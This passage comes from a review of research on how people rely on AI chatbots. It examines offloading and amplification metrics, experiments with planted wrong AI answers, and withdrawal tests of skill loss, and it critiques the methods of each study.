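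Researchers can also ask people how hard they thought or how much they trusted the AI. Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed collected such ratings. But people can report only the reliance they noticed, and a pleasant experience can bias their answers. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment in which people found an AI search tool more satisfying even when they made less accurate decisions with it.

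### The offloading score

Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, use process traces to estimate how much work a person would have done without AI. Software records keystrokes, clicks and screenshots, and an AI model turns the recording into a list of steps, such as "modify the page's layout". A language model then picks out the steps that involved AI. For each of these, it writes the steps that an average person would have needed alone. If *n* is the number of steps observed and *m* is the number in the imagined workflow without AI:

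offloading score = (*m* − *n*) ÷ *m*

Suppose a programmer's workflow has ten steps, three of them with AI. Without AI, the programmer would have needed two, five and six steps to do the work of those three, or 13 in total. Adding the seven other steps gives an *m* of 20, so the score is (20 − 10) ÷ 20, or 0.5, which means the AI saved half the steps.

To validate the offloading score, Padmakumar and colleagues had 40 freelance developers build small web applications with any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and half had four. Earlier research had found that time pressure makes people rely more on tools, so a valid measure should be higher in the one-hour group. The score averaged 0.45 in that group and 0.31 in the other. Two alternatives, the share of code that came from AI and self-rated mental demand, did not differ significantly between the groups. However, the difference in the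 share of code was close to significant (15% against 5%, *p* = 0.072), so the study is weak evidence that the new score is better than that much simpler measure.

The score depends on whether the imagined steps are realistic. Twenty of the developers each rated five imagined replacements for steps in their own work. The researchers count over 85% of the replacements as plausible, but that includes neutral ratings, and only a little over 60% were rated clearly favorably. In another check, the researchers replaced some AI-assisted steps with the imagined human ones, and the score fell. This adds little evidence, because the swap raises *n* and leaves *m* unchanged, which makes a lower score almost certain under the formula.

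A larger problem is that steps can take very different amounts of thought. Typing out routine code and choosing how to store a user's data might each count as one step. The imagined worker is also average, so a beginner and an expert who used AI in the same way would get the same score, even though the expert might have needed far fewer steps alone. A score of 0.5 supports the claim that AI saved about half the visible steps, but not that it replaced half the thinking.

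The same study suggests that less effort need not mean less understanding. Afterward, the developers answered ten questions about how their own programs worked. Those who offloaded more gave only slightly worse answers (a correlation of −0.145). Eleven developers understood their programs well even with moderate or high offloading. Five of them had used AI for features they didn't know how to build, and one described planning back and forth with the model. Excluding these 11 strengthens the correlation to −0.44, but that figure is hard to trust because the researchers singled them out after seeing the results.

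### Metrics for amplification and delegation

Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, start from performance instead of steps. They call it amplification when a person and an AI together do better than either alone and the person's own ability survives. In delegation, the person progressively hands over the reasoning. Their four metrics use the score of the person alone (*H*), the AI alone (*A*) and the two together (*T*):

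amplification index = (*T* − the higher of *H* and *A*) ÷ the higher of *H* and *A*

dependency ratio = *A* ÷ *T*

human reliance index = 1 − dependency ratio

drift rate = change in *H* ÷ time between the two tests

In Di Santi and Florida's example, an engineer diagnoses 70% of faults correctly, the AI 80%, and the two together 92%. These figures give an amplification index of 0.15, a dependency ratio of 0.87 and a human reliance index of 0.13. Di Santi and Florida treat a dependency ratio between 0.8 and 1 as a warning of delegation.

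The amplification index is demanding because it is positive only if the pair beats both the deference baseline and the person working alone. A person who accepts every answer from a better AI gets an index of zero, however much their accuracy improves. The dependency ratio is less useful. Whenever the AI alone beats the person alone, the ratio adds no information, because the amplification index equals 1 divided by the dependency ratio, minus 1. The ratio also doesn't show who did the work. If the person and the AI each score 90% alone and 92% together, the ratio is 0.98, even if the person solved every problem before looking at the AI's answer.

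Measuring the drift rate means repeating a withdrawal test over time. Di Santi and Florida take a rate of zero or above to mean that unaided ability has survived. But a student whose unaided score rises by 5 points in a year with AI might have gained 15 without it, and researchers would need a comparison group to detect that loss. Di Santi and Florida have so far tried the metrics only in computer simulations, with assumed rules for how people learn and forget.

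The offloading score describes how a person did one task, and the drift rate describes how their ability changes over time. Someone could therefore have a high offloading score and a positive drift rate, for example by handing over half the steps of a project and learning from the result.

### What the measures miss in conversations

Most of these measures suit a single question with one piece of advice and one correct answer. Ibrahim and colleagues identify three gaps that appear in ordinary chatbot use.

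Influence builds up over a conversation. A user planning a career change may reject the chatbot's final recommendation but still choose among options it introduced in its first reply. An override rate would count the rejection as independence. Ibrahim and colleagues propose tracking how much each turn shapes what the user does next.

Another problem is that a long answer can be partly right, and people can accept only some of it. A user may adopt an argument and reject its conclusion, or the reverse. The proposed remedy is to compare the AI's text with the user's at several levels, from single words to whole topics. This would show which parts the user kept, but not whether the user had thought about them.

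The last gap concerns questions with no agreed right answer. For these, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest calling reliance appropriate when a person relies on the AI and gets the outcome they wanted, sometimes judged days or weeks later. By that standard, copying a correct answer without reading the explanation is appropriate. It may well be, if the answer was all the person wanted, but measuring outcomes alone cannot detect lost deliberation. Ibrahim and colleagues also recommend recording whether people check what the AI tells them, since heavy reliance with little checking may be a warning sign even when the results look good.

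The table matches each measure to the period it covers and the strongest claim it can support by itself.

| Measure | Time scale | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | During the task | How often people who consult the AI reject its answers |
| Accuracy on faulty-answer trials, against a group without AI | During the task | Wrong AI answers cause errors that people would otherwise avoid |
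| Weight on advice | During the task | How far people move toward the AI's estimate |
| Correct acceptance and correct rejection | During the task | How well people tell good advice from bad after answering alone |
| Withdrawal test soon afterward | Minutes to days | Earlier AI use changes unaided performance |
| Repeated withdrawal tests with a comparison group (drift rate) | Months to years | AI use erodes or builds skill |
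| Judgment suspension | During the task | AI changes how often people decline to answer |
| Calibration | During the task | Confidence is too high or too low overall |
| Telling one's right answers from one's wrong ones | During the task | People know which of their answers need checking |
| Response time, edits and verification clicks | During the task | AI changes how long people work, what they alter and what they look up |
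| Thinking aloud | During the task | People voice reasons, doubts or checks |
| Brain recordings | During the task | Brain activity differs between ways of working |
| Self-report | Any | What people believe about their own effort and reliance |
| Offloading score | During the task | Roughly what share of visible steps AI saved |
| Amplification index | During the task | The person and the AI together beat the better of the two alone |

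## Experiments in which the AI is deliberately wrong

Ordinary experiments can't easily distinguish lost judgment from efficient delegation, because following an AI system's answer is often sensible. Planting an error removes part of this difficulty. If the chatbot wrongly answers 100 to the widgets problem and the person writes 100, following it was a mistake, however much effort it saved. But the person may still have had good reason to expect a correct answer, for example after using the chatbot for a year and seldom catching an error. Planted errors can therefore show that people accept mistakes they would have avoided alone, but not that they were foolish to trust the tool.

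### Puzzles with a chatbot that is right half the time

Shaw and Nave ran three such experiments with 1,372 people, who each faced seven puzzles like the widgets problem. In the first, 359 people came to a university laboratory. Of these, 121 worked alone and 238 had ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) beside each puzzle, to use or ignore. For each puzzle, Shaw and Nave randomly set the chatbot to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation in both cases.

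People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

Access to the chatbot helped on average, even though it was wrong about half the time. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the two scores average about 51%, 5 points better than working alone. Someone who copied every answer would have scored about 50%, also slightly better than the average person working alone, but checking each answer properly would have worked much better than copying.

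Average confidence rose from 65.3% to 77.0% with the chatbot. Since accuracy rose too, overconfidence increased less, from about 20 points to about 26. In the third experiment, people rated their confidence after every puzzle, and the difference was smaller, with averages of 77.5% without the chatbot and 82.2% with it. Overconfidence was about 25 points in both cases. But people were as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right, so their confidence was little help in spotting its errors.

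### What the follow rate hides

The 79.8% figure overstates the damage. Of every 100 puzzles on which the chatbot was wrong, people consulted it on about 53 and copied its answer on about 42. Yet they solved only about 14 fewer than people working alone. So roughly two-thirds of the copied errors must have come from people who would have got the puzzle wrong anyway, many with the same tempting answer.

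On the other hand, the 14-point loss makes the effect of consulting look too small, because it includes all the puzzles on which people never opened the chatbot. If access affects accuracy only when people consult, the whole loss falls on the puzzles where they did:

loss among consulters = 14.3 points ÷ 0.528 ≈ 27 points

The assumption could fail if knowing that help is one click away makes people think less hard even when they never ask for it. Some of the loss would then occur among people who didn't consult the AI, and 27 points would be too high. In the second experiment, people who used the chatbot once or never were about as accurate as people without one. This supports the assumption only weakly, because people who avoid chatbots may differ in other ways from those who use them.

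The estimate also suggests that people did not save the chatbot for puzzles they couldn't solve. When the chatbot was wrong, at most 20.2% of those who consulted it answered correctly, because the rest copied its error. Adding back the 27 points implies that at most about 47% of them would have been right alone, close to the 45.8% in the group without AI.

Even a loss of 27 points does not directly measure crowding out. One person may copy the chatbot's answer of 100 without thinking, while another works out the correct answer, 5, but switches to 100 after seeing the chatbot's answer. Both answer incorrectly, but only the first may have skipped deliberation. Shaw and Nave classify cases by outcome. Across their experiments, people adopted 73.2% of the wrong answers they consulted, which the researchers count as surrender. In 19.7% of cases, people rejected the chatbot's answer and solved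 the puzzle correctly, which the researchers count as offloading. In the remaining 7.1%, people rejected the chatbot's answer but were still wrong. Under this classification, someone who checks the chatbot's answer carefully but misses the error and adopts it has also surrendered.

### Time pressure, payment and feedback

In the second experiment, 485 people could use the chatbot on all but one randomly placed puzzle, and about half of them had only 30 seconds per puzzle. On the puzzle without AI, the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. People with the limit opened the chatbot no more often than those without it (49.9% of puzzles versus 53.9%).

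Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, those under a time limit answered correctly 71.3% of the time when it was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. Without the time limit, the figures were 80.0% and 20.4%. A correct chatbot more than made up for the lack of time. People under the limit followed 67.4% of the chatbot's right answers and 72.3% of its wrong ones, so they showed no sign of telling them apart. That pattern may be partly an artifact, because Shaw and Nave counted running out of time as a wrong answer. Someone who agreed with a correct chatbot but typed too slowly may have been counted as rejecting it.

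The third experiment, with 450 people, tested whether motivation helps people reject wrong AI answers. About half the participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each question they answered correctly, and were told immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong AI answers they consulted, compared with 20.0% in the other group. They also followed slightly more of the correct ones, so they were not simply distrusting every answer.

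The comparison with working alone is less encouraging:

| | No AI | AI right | AI wrong | Loss when AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 11.7 points |
| Payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 18.7 points |

Payment and feedback made people better at the puzzles in general, including the one they did without the chatbot, but did not reduce the damage from a wrong answer. The damage was larger with payment and feedback, though the difference could easily be chance because each person did only one puzzle without the chatbot. People overrode the chatbot more often partly because they could now solve more of the puzzles, so the higher override rate overstates how much protection they gained against its mistakes.

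The design also cannot separate the effects of payment and feedback. Payment gives people a reason to check, while feedback shows them that they have been getting puzzles wrong, which is evidence that the chatbot is unreliable.

### Who follows wrong answers

In the first experiment, people who scored one standard deviation higher on trust in AI had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer, while those who scored one standard deviation higher on a two-minute intelligence test had about a quarter of the odds. People who enjoy effortful thinking did better when the chatbot was wrong, apparently because they consulted it less. They were not reliably better at rejecting a wrong answer once they had read it.

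These are correlations. Participants also rated their trust after doing the puzzles, so copying the chatbot's answers may have led some of them to report more trust, rather than trust leading them to copy.

### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

People can catch a wrong answer to a widgets puzzle by thinking, but thinking can't supply a fact they don't know, and they do best to admit they don't know it. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied questions about such facts in five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* or the car a character drives in an Italian comedy. Participants could always decline to answer.

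The researchers asked about details that people rarely write about online, so that a language model would be likely to make up an answer. Their model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always did. Participants in the first experiment queried the model live, but about 10% of requests failed. The later experiments used 18 stored answers from the first, three for each question. At least one of the 18 was correct under the researchers' scoring key, which accepts "green" for the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, so someone who copied every answer would score about 6%.

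| Experiment | Payment for accuracy | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a (live model) | No | 36% | 6% | | |
| 1b (stored answers) | No | 44% | 3% | | |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 (advice shown unasked) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
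| 4 (advice shown unasked) | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Participants almost never suspended judgment by answering "I don't know" when AI advice was available. Across all the unpaid conditions, correct answers fell from 27.5% without the advice to 9.2% with it, so the advice also replaced some answers that people would have got right on their own. In experiment 3, unpaid participants with AI gave about 47 more wrong answers per 100 questions than those without it. On net, about 30 of these replaced an "I don't know" and 17 replaced a correct answer.

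The effect on confidence was far larger than in the puzzle experiments. Without AI or payment, participants in experiment 2 averaged 29.6 out of 100 in confidence and got 28% right, so on average they were well calibrated. With AI, their confidence averaged 75.9 and they got 10% right.

Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that people accept less certainty once they see a fluent answer. A simpler explanation is that participants required as much certainty as before but misjudged how likely the AI was to be right. Paid participants gained or lost 10 cents on each answer, so responding was worthwhile if they were more than 50% confident. Those with AI reported an average confidence of 73.5, so they may not have lowered their standard at all.

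### Payment without feedback, and advice nobody asked for

These participants received no feedback, so the experiments show the effect of payment alone. Paid participants asked for advice less often (on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3 in experiment 3) and gave more correct answers when AI was available. But on the averages from that experiment, a paid participant would still lose about 36 cents over the six questions with AI, compared with about 3 cents without it.

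The researchers preregistered the prediction that payment would make people decline more often but that AI would weaken this effect. None of the three experiments that tested the prediction supported it (*p* = 0.31, 0.51 and 0.78). In experiment 3, payment raised the share of questions that people declined by 9 percentage points without AI and by 6 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The proportional increase was larger with AI, from about 2% to 8%, partly because the starting share was so low. AI and payment seem to have had largely independent effects, and the effect of AI was by far the larger.

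In experiment 4, the advice appeared automatically beside each question, as AI summaries now do in many search engines. The results barely changed, which is unsurprising because people who had a choice had requested advice on most questions. Unpaid participants got 7% right, close to the 6% they would have scored by copying all the advice.

Showing the advice to everyone helps explain how payment works. In the earlier experiments, paid participants might have done better only because they asked for advice less often. Here participants could not avoid the advice, yet payment raised their correct answers from 7% to 14%, so paid participants must have rejected more of it. Payment also reduced the loss caused by bad advice from 20 points to 13. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether people looked up answers elsewhere, so some of this improvement may have come from web searches rather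 than from people trusting their own memory.

Dolan (2026) reports in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds* that Shaw argues experiments should let people decide whether and how to consult a live chatbot. This design is closer to ordinary chatbot use and shows how often people seek help. Showing everyone the advice instead gives a cleaner estimate of the effect of reading it, without dividing by the share of people who consulted the chatbot. It also resembles software that offers suggestions unasked.

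### Trick questions and small stakes

Both sets of questions are unusual. The puzzles have a wrong answer that feels right, and Shaw and Nave had the chatbot give that answer. People might catch an error more easily if it clashed with their intuition. Most people have no intuition about the film questions and nothing to check the advice against. Shaw told Dolan that the puzzle experiments are "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map" of everyday AI use. Other researchers have planted wrong answers in nutrition decisions, mazes and quizzes, according to the review by Blanchard and colleagues, so the method does not depend on trick questions.

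The stakes were also low, since participants lost little by getting a turtle's color wrong. On the cost-benefit account of thinking, people should check less when little depends on the answer. The effects of payment fit that account, but they came from sums of 10 or 20 cents and are weak evidence of how a doctor or an accountant would behave. Larger rewards, or having to justify one's answer to someone else, might close more of the gap. A trial registered in August 2026, *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives*, is set to vary both pay and time limits.

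### Frequent errors and reasonable trust

Few people would keep using a chatbot they knew was wrong half the time. The newer models that Marcoccia and colleagues tested in July 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, got most of the film questions right, although all three failed on the Italian comedy. The balance of benefit and harm depends heavily on the error rate. If people treated a chatbot that was right 95% of the time as they treated the one in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, they would get about 69% of the puzzles right, compared with 46% without it. Its mistakes would cause less than one extra error per 100 puzzles. Even a few such errors could matter a lot if the questions were about drug doses.

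Frequent errors give users more chances to become wary, so these experiments could understate how easily people would miss a rare error. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) predicts that people will use AI less after seeing more errors, especially on easy tasks. But people have to notice the errors first. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, confidence did not fall significantly as the number of wrong answers rose. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), a model that was always wrong persuaded people as well as one that was always right when they received no feedback.

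The hardest objection to answer is that participants were right to trust the AI, given what they knew. Marcoccia and colleagues say that the loss of judgment suspension cannot be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants had no answer key, and they did not know which model they were using or that the researchers had picked questions it was likely to get wrong. If they judged it by the best chatbots available at the time, they had reason to expect mostly correct answers.

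The response to payment shows that some people could have rejected bad advice but had not bothered to, which is evidence that they skipped thinking. That may have been reasonable when nothing depended on the answer. A better test would be to tell participants how often the AI is wrong. If they knew it was right only half the time and still followed 80% of its wrong answers on puzzles they could solve, it would be much harder to call their trust reasonable.

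The effect of the chatbot's manner is also unclear. Shaw told Wharton Executive Education (2026) that AI "speaks with confidence, carries few markers of doubt". In his experiments with Nave, the chatbot gave wrong answers as confidently as right ones, so the results cannot show whether people would have been more careful with a hesitant chatbot. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments also did not test whether humanlike cues cause people to surrender.

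The basic finding has held up so far, though mostly in studies by the people who first reported it. Shaw and Nave found the same pattern in all three of their experiments, and Marcoccia and colleagues replicated their own first experiment. The film experiments, run by a separate team with a different task and model, also loosely replicate the puzzle experiments. No independent team appears to have published a direct replication of the puzzle experiments yet.

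## Experiments in which AI help is taken away

An AI system that is always right can still leave people worse off if they later have to work without it. Copying a correct answer does no harm at the time, but the person may learn less or become less willing to work through the next problem alone. Researchers look for these effects with withdrawal tests, in which people lose access to the AI after using it.

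### Fractions and reading with a chatbot that disappears

Liu and colleagues ran three of these experiments with 1,222 American adults. In the first, 354 people did 15 fraction problems, starting with sums such as 3/5 + 1/4 and building up to problems with three steps. Of these people, 191 had a chatbot running GPT-5 beside each of the first 12 problems. It already had the solution, so they could type "answer?" and get it. The researchers then removed the chatbot, and everyone did the same three final problems alone. People could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on how many they solved.

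People who had started with the chatbot solved 57% of the final problems, compared with 74% for the control group, who had worked alone throughout. The chatbot group also skipped more of the final problems (20% against 11%).

Part of this gap probably comes from whom the researchers excluded. They wanted only people who could do basic fractions, so they removed anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, along with anyone who failed an attention check. But someone with the chatbot could pass the fractions test by copying. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, so the AI group probably kept more people who were bad at fractions. If all the excluded people would have scored zero on the final problems, the averages for everyone who took part would be 54% without AI and 55% with it, and the gap would disappear. That assumption is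 probably too extreme, but people who can't solve three of 12 problems are unlikely to do well on three more.

Liu and colleagues pointed out this problem and designed their second experiment, with 667 people, to avoid it. Everyone first tried three easy problems without help, and the researchers excluded those who solved none of them or failed the attention check. This removed about 12% of the AI group and 13% of the controls. The controls also got a sidebar with worked examples, which disappeared when the chatbot did, so that both groups saw their screen change before the test.

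The gap shrank from 17 points in the first experiment to 6. The 6-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.019), and it was about the same size among people who had solved all three easy problems. But the difference in skipping could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.24).

In the third experiment, 201 people answered reading questions like those on the SAT, an American college admission test. For each question, they read two short texts that disagreed, for example about whether video gaming is a sport, and had to say how one author would respond to the other. Everyone answered five practice questions, with or without the chatbot, and then three more alone.

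| Experiment | People analyzed | Solved, controls | Solved, after AI | Skipped, controls | Skipped, after AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fractions) | 305 | 74% | 57% | 11% | 20% |
| 2 (fractions, with pretest) | 585 | 77% | 71% | 7% | 10% |
| 3 (reading, with pretest) | 168 | 89% | 76% | 1% | 8% |

Skipped problems count as unsolved, so skipping explains some of the gap in solving. But even if people would have solved every extra problem they skipped, skipping would account for only about half of the gap in each experiment (9 of 17 points, 3 of 6, and 7 of 13). The rest comes from wrong answers to attempted problems, which lost patience can't explain unless it also makes people careless.

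### Learning a skill from scratch

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied people learning something new. Anthropic, which develops the Claude chatbots, recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers for the experiment. They all used the programming language Python regularly, but none knew Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that handle several tasks at once. They had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio, and one group had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

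The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, and the group without AI averaged 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. People without AI had run into more errors while working, and the researchers suspect that fixing them taught them how to debug.

The AI group learned less and finished only about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance. The saving was small partly because some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. Saving half an hour might have justified learning less for someone who needed Trio only once. The researchers had encouraged everyone to work as fast as possible, which may have led people to ask for code when they would otherwise have tried to understand it.

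*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) found a similar pattern in an experiment comparing 29 programming students who had AI with 26 who did not. On one task the AI group took 5.9 minutes and the others took 11.4, but the AI group scored lower on a quiz about the material, both right after the session and at a later test. Immediately afterward, 85% of the students without AI could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 48% of those with AI. At the later test, 41% of the AI group could not recall any line, compared with 4% of the others. Recalling a line is a poor test of understanding, however, because a student who pasted in code without composing it may still know what the program does.

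### Answers, hints and the people who choose them

After their second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used the chatbot. Most (61%) had mainly asked for answers, 27% had asked for hints or clarifications, and 12% reported not using it. People who had asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group's 77%. Because people chose how to use the chatbot, this difference doesn't establish that asking for hints protects them.

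The 37 people who could use the chatbot but reported not using it are a good reason to doubt this. They solved 89% of the final problems, 12 points more than the controls. These 37 people were probably more able or more motivated to begin with, and three easy problems at the start were not enough to reveal it. If such differences between people can produce a 12-point gap between two groups that didn't use AI, they can also produce the 11-point gap between people who asked for hints and people who asked for answers.

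Comparing people with their own earlier scores does not solve the problem. The non-users improved by 11 points between the easy problems and the final ones, while the controls improved by 1. Hints may even have done some harm, since the people who chose them did no better than the controls. They should have done better if they, too, were more able than average.

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the programmers and sorted the AI users by how they had worked. People who had the assistant write or fix their code averaged below 40% on the quiz, while those who used it to understand the code averaged 65% or more. The highest average, 86%, came from people who had the assistant write the code and then questioned it about the result, but there were only two. The seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65%, roughly what people scored without AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026)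 points out that Shen and Tamkin report no formal test of these differences, and Anthropic does not claim that the ways of working caused them.

Testing whether hints are safer than answers requires randomly assigning people to get one or the other. *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) came close to this. Its 132 participants, all with university degrees, solved puzzles in which they used clues to put six objects in order. They worked alone for eight minutes, then with or without help for 20 minutes, then alone again for eight. One group could ask a simulated AI for the position of one object per puzzle, and another could ask for the positions of three. The help was always correct. Participants earned a bonus for solving puzzles, and each request reduced it slightly.

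The one-object group did no better in the last phase than the three-object group, although it should have if smaller hints protect learning by leaving people more to work out. It placed fewer objects correctly per minute than the controls, but the difference was not significant by the usual standard (*p* = 0.08). The three-object group did about as well as the controls. These hints only stated facts, which people could sometimes already get from the clues, so a tutor's hint about how to approach a puzzle might work differently. With only about 40 people per group, the experiment could also have missed a gap as small as the one in Liu and colleagues' second experiment.

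A trial that began in August 2026, *Conditions of AI Engagement in Learning*, should provide better evidence. It randomly assigns people to one of five study conditions, including one without hints, then tests everyone unaided. People earn a bonus for each correct answer in both phases, so they have a reason to keep trying after the help ends.

### Who loses most

Wu and colleagues also matched the 24 heaviest users of the AI with people who had performed similarly at the start but never asked for help. In the final phase the heavy users took longer per puzzle (116 seconds against 78) and placed fewer of the six objects correctly (4.2 against 5.0). Light users did as well as their matches, or slightly better.

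The researchers matched people on their first puzzles but not on motivation. Their comparison group also combined people who had no AI with people who had it but never asked it for help. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that people who turn down help do unusually well, so the harm from heavy use is probably smaller than these figures imply.

People who did worse at the start asked for help more often. In the three-object group, the weaker half requested it on 37% of puzzles and the stronger half on 22%. After the help ended, the stronger half placed 2.6 more objects per minute than the weaker half, compared with a gap of 1.5 among people who never had AI. This suggests that AI help may widen gaps in ability, but each half contained only about 20 people, and Wu and colleagues report no test of whether the two gaps differ.

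The weaker half of the three-object group also rated themselves slightly higher than the stronger half on having found a strategy for the puzzles. If AI help keeps people from seeing how little they have learned, they may not realize they need more practice.

### Missed practice or damaged ability?

Liu and colleagues conclude that AI assistance impairs independent performance, but they compared AI users with controls who were gaining practice before the test. The controls had worked on 11 or 12 fraction problems by hand and had seen the solution each time they got one wrong. This was useful revision for adults who had not multiplied fractions since school.

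The scores in the second experiment fit this explanation well. The final test was harder than the pretest, because two of its three problems took more than one step, while the pretest problems all took one. The controls solved about 76% of the pretest problems and 77% of the final ones, which suggests that practice made up for the added difficulty. People who mainly asked the chatbot for answers also solved about 76% at the start, but only 65% at the end. Missing the practice could produce the same drop without any loss of ability.

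One of the test's three problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had already appeared among the practice problems in both fraction experiments. Someone who had worked it out by hand a few minutes earlier had an advantage over someone who had copied the answer.

Missed practice might also explain some of the skipping, since people who don't know how to do a problem have more reason to skip it. Liu and colleagues instead treat skipping as a sign of low motivation, independent of ability, because wrong answers carried no penalty.

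Frustration is another possible explanation. People knew from the start that the chatbot would be missing for some problems, but it disappeared without warning just after the hardest practice problems. The controls in the second experiment lost their sidebar of three worked examples at the same moment, but that is much less annoying than losing a tool that solves everything.

Pay was also flat, so anyone who wanted to finish quickly had good reason to skip problems. This was true for both groups and can't create a gap by itself, but it lets a small difference in willingness to try affect the scores. That difference could come from irritation, from a shifted sense of how long a problem should take (the mechanism Liu and colleagues favor), or from the instructions, which encouraged only the controls to take their time in the second and third experiments.

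One extra group would help separate missed practice from the other explanations. Its members would spend the practice period on something unrelated, with no fractions and no AI. The gap then splits into two parts:

gap = (score after practice − score after no practice) + (score after no practice − score after AI)

The gap between people who practiced alone and people who used AI can reflect both the benefit of practice that AI users missed and any harm beyond that. Suppose people score 77% after practicing alone, 71% after an unrelated task and 71% after using AI. Missed practice then explains the entire 6-point gap. If the AI users scored 68% instead, the gap would be 9 points, and 3 of them would need another explanation. If they scored 74%, they would have learned something from the chatbot's solutions, though less than from practice.

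Researchers could then pay a random half of each group for correct answers. If the second part of the gap shrinks with pay, low effort is probably responsible. A test the next day would show whether the rest was only passing frustration or impatience. Another group could copy from a printed answer key, to check whether the harm comes from AI or from any source of ready answers. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Shen and Tamkin included a group that did not practice.

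Missed practice can still be a serious loss, as when a student lets a chatbot do the homework for a year. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, missed learning was the only possible loss, because no participant knew Trio beforehand. But people can make up for missed practice by practicing later, though this may not be worth the effort if they will never need the skill without AI. Damage to a skill someone already had, or to their willingness to think through problems of any kind, would be a much stronger reason to worry.

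### Brain recordings of essay writers

The most publicized withdrawal experiment is also one of the weakest. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays in three sessions. One group of 18 used ChatGPT, another used a search engine, and the third used no tools. In a fourth session with 18 people, those who had used ChatGPT wrote unaided, and those who had written unaided used ChatGPT. The study took four months.

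The researchers report that connectivity, the link between signals from different parts of the scalp, was strongest in people who wrote without tools, weaker in search engine users and weakest in ChatGPT users. ChatGPT users also had trouble quoting from essays they had finished minutes earlier. This is not very surprising, because the chatbot had done much of the writing. The findings show that people worked differently with ChatGPT, but not that they lost any ability.

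The fourth session comes closer to testing that. When writing unaided, the former ChatGPT users had lower connectivity than the no-tools group had reached in its later sessions. Kosmyna and colleagues call such lasting harm "cognitive debt". But in their summary of results, the former ChatGPT users were also above the no-tools group's first-session level. If ChatGPT had damaged their ability to write, one might expect them to fall below that level. Their intermediate level looks more like the result of missed practice, perhaps raised somewhat by familiarity, since everyone in the fourth session chose a topic they had written about before. Teachers also gave their unaided essays high scores.

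In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate that Kosmyna and colleagues' study needed about 159 participants to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. The usual standard is 80%, but a fourth session with 18 people is far too small by either standard. Stanković and colleagues also point out that the study ran up to 1,000 statistical analyses of the brain data and does not make clear how it corrected for the false positives that so many tests produce.

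The connectivity results are also easy to misread. A "significant connection" in this study is one that was stronger in one group than in another, so the number of such connections does not measure how active anyone's brain was. In one frequency band, the ChatGPT group had a higher count than the group without tools. Even if connectivity were lower in one group, that would not necessarily mean its members were thinking less.

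The evidence on memory also has gaps. Stanković and colleagues found that the paper gives contradictory accounts of which group quoted more accurately in the fourth session. They also note that search engine users could quote their essays about as well as people without tools, which doesn't fit the idea that the debt grows with the amount of outside help. They suggest testing the claim properly by adding a control group that returns to a familiar topic with the same tool as before.

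### Null results and later tests

Some experiments have found no loss. In *Learning with AI Assistance* (Karny, Mayer and colleagues, 2024), people played a game of intercepting moving targets while an AI suggested the best moves. The suggestions neither helped nor harmed their learning. But a fast game like this may have little in common with arithmetic or programming.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews an experiment by Fan and colleagues that is closer to ordinary chatbot use. Among 117 people, those with ChatGPT wrote better essays and gained about as much knowledge as the others, even though records of their work showed that they monitored themselves less. Efficient delegation should produce this pattern of less thinking during a task and no loss afterward. But a study of this size could miss a small loss, and the knowledge tests may not have covered what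 people skipped.

Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after taking the chatbot away, so their experiments can't show how long the effect lasts, and no independent team appears to have repeated them yet. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* reports that Barcaui (2025) gave 120 people a surprise test after 45 days. Those who had studied with unrestricted access to a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in traditional ways. Passing frustration is unlikely to explain a gap after that long, but the chatbot users may have studied less thoroughly, so missed practice could again be the reason.

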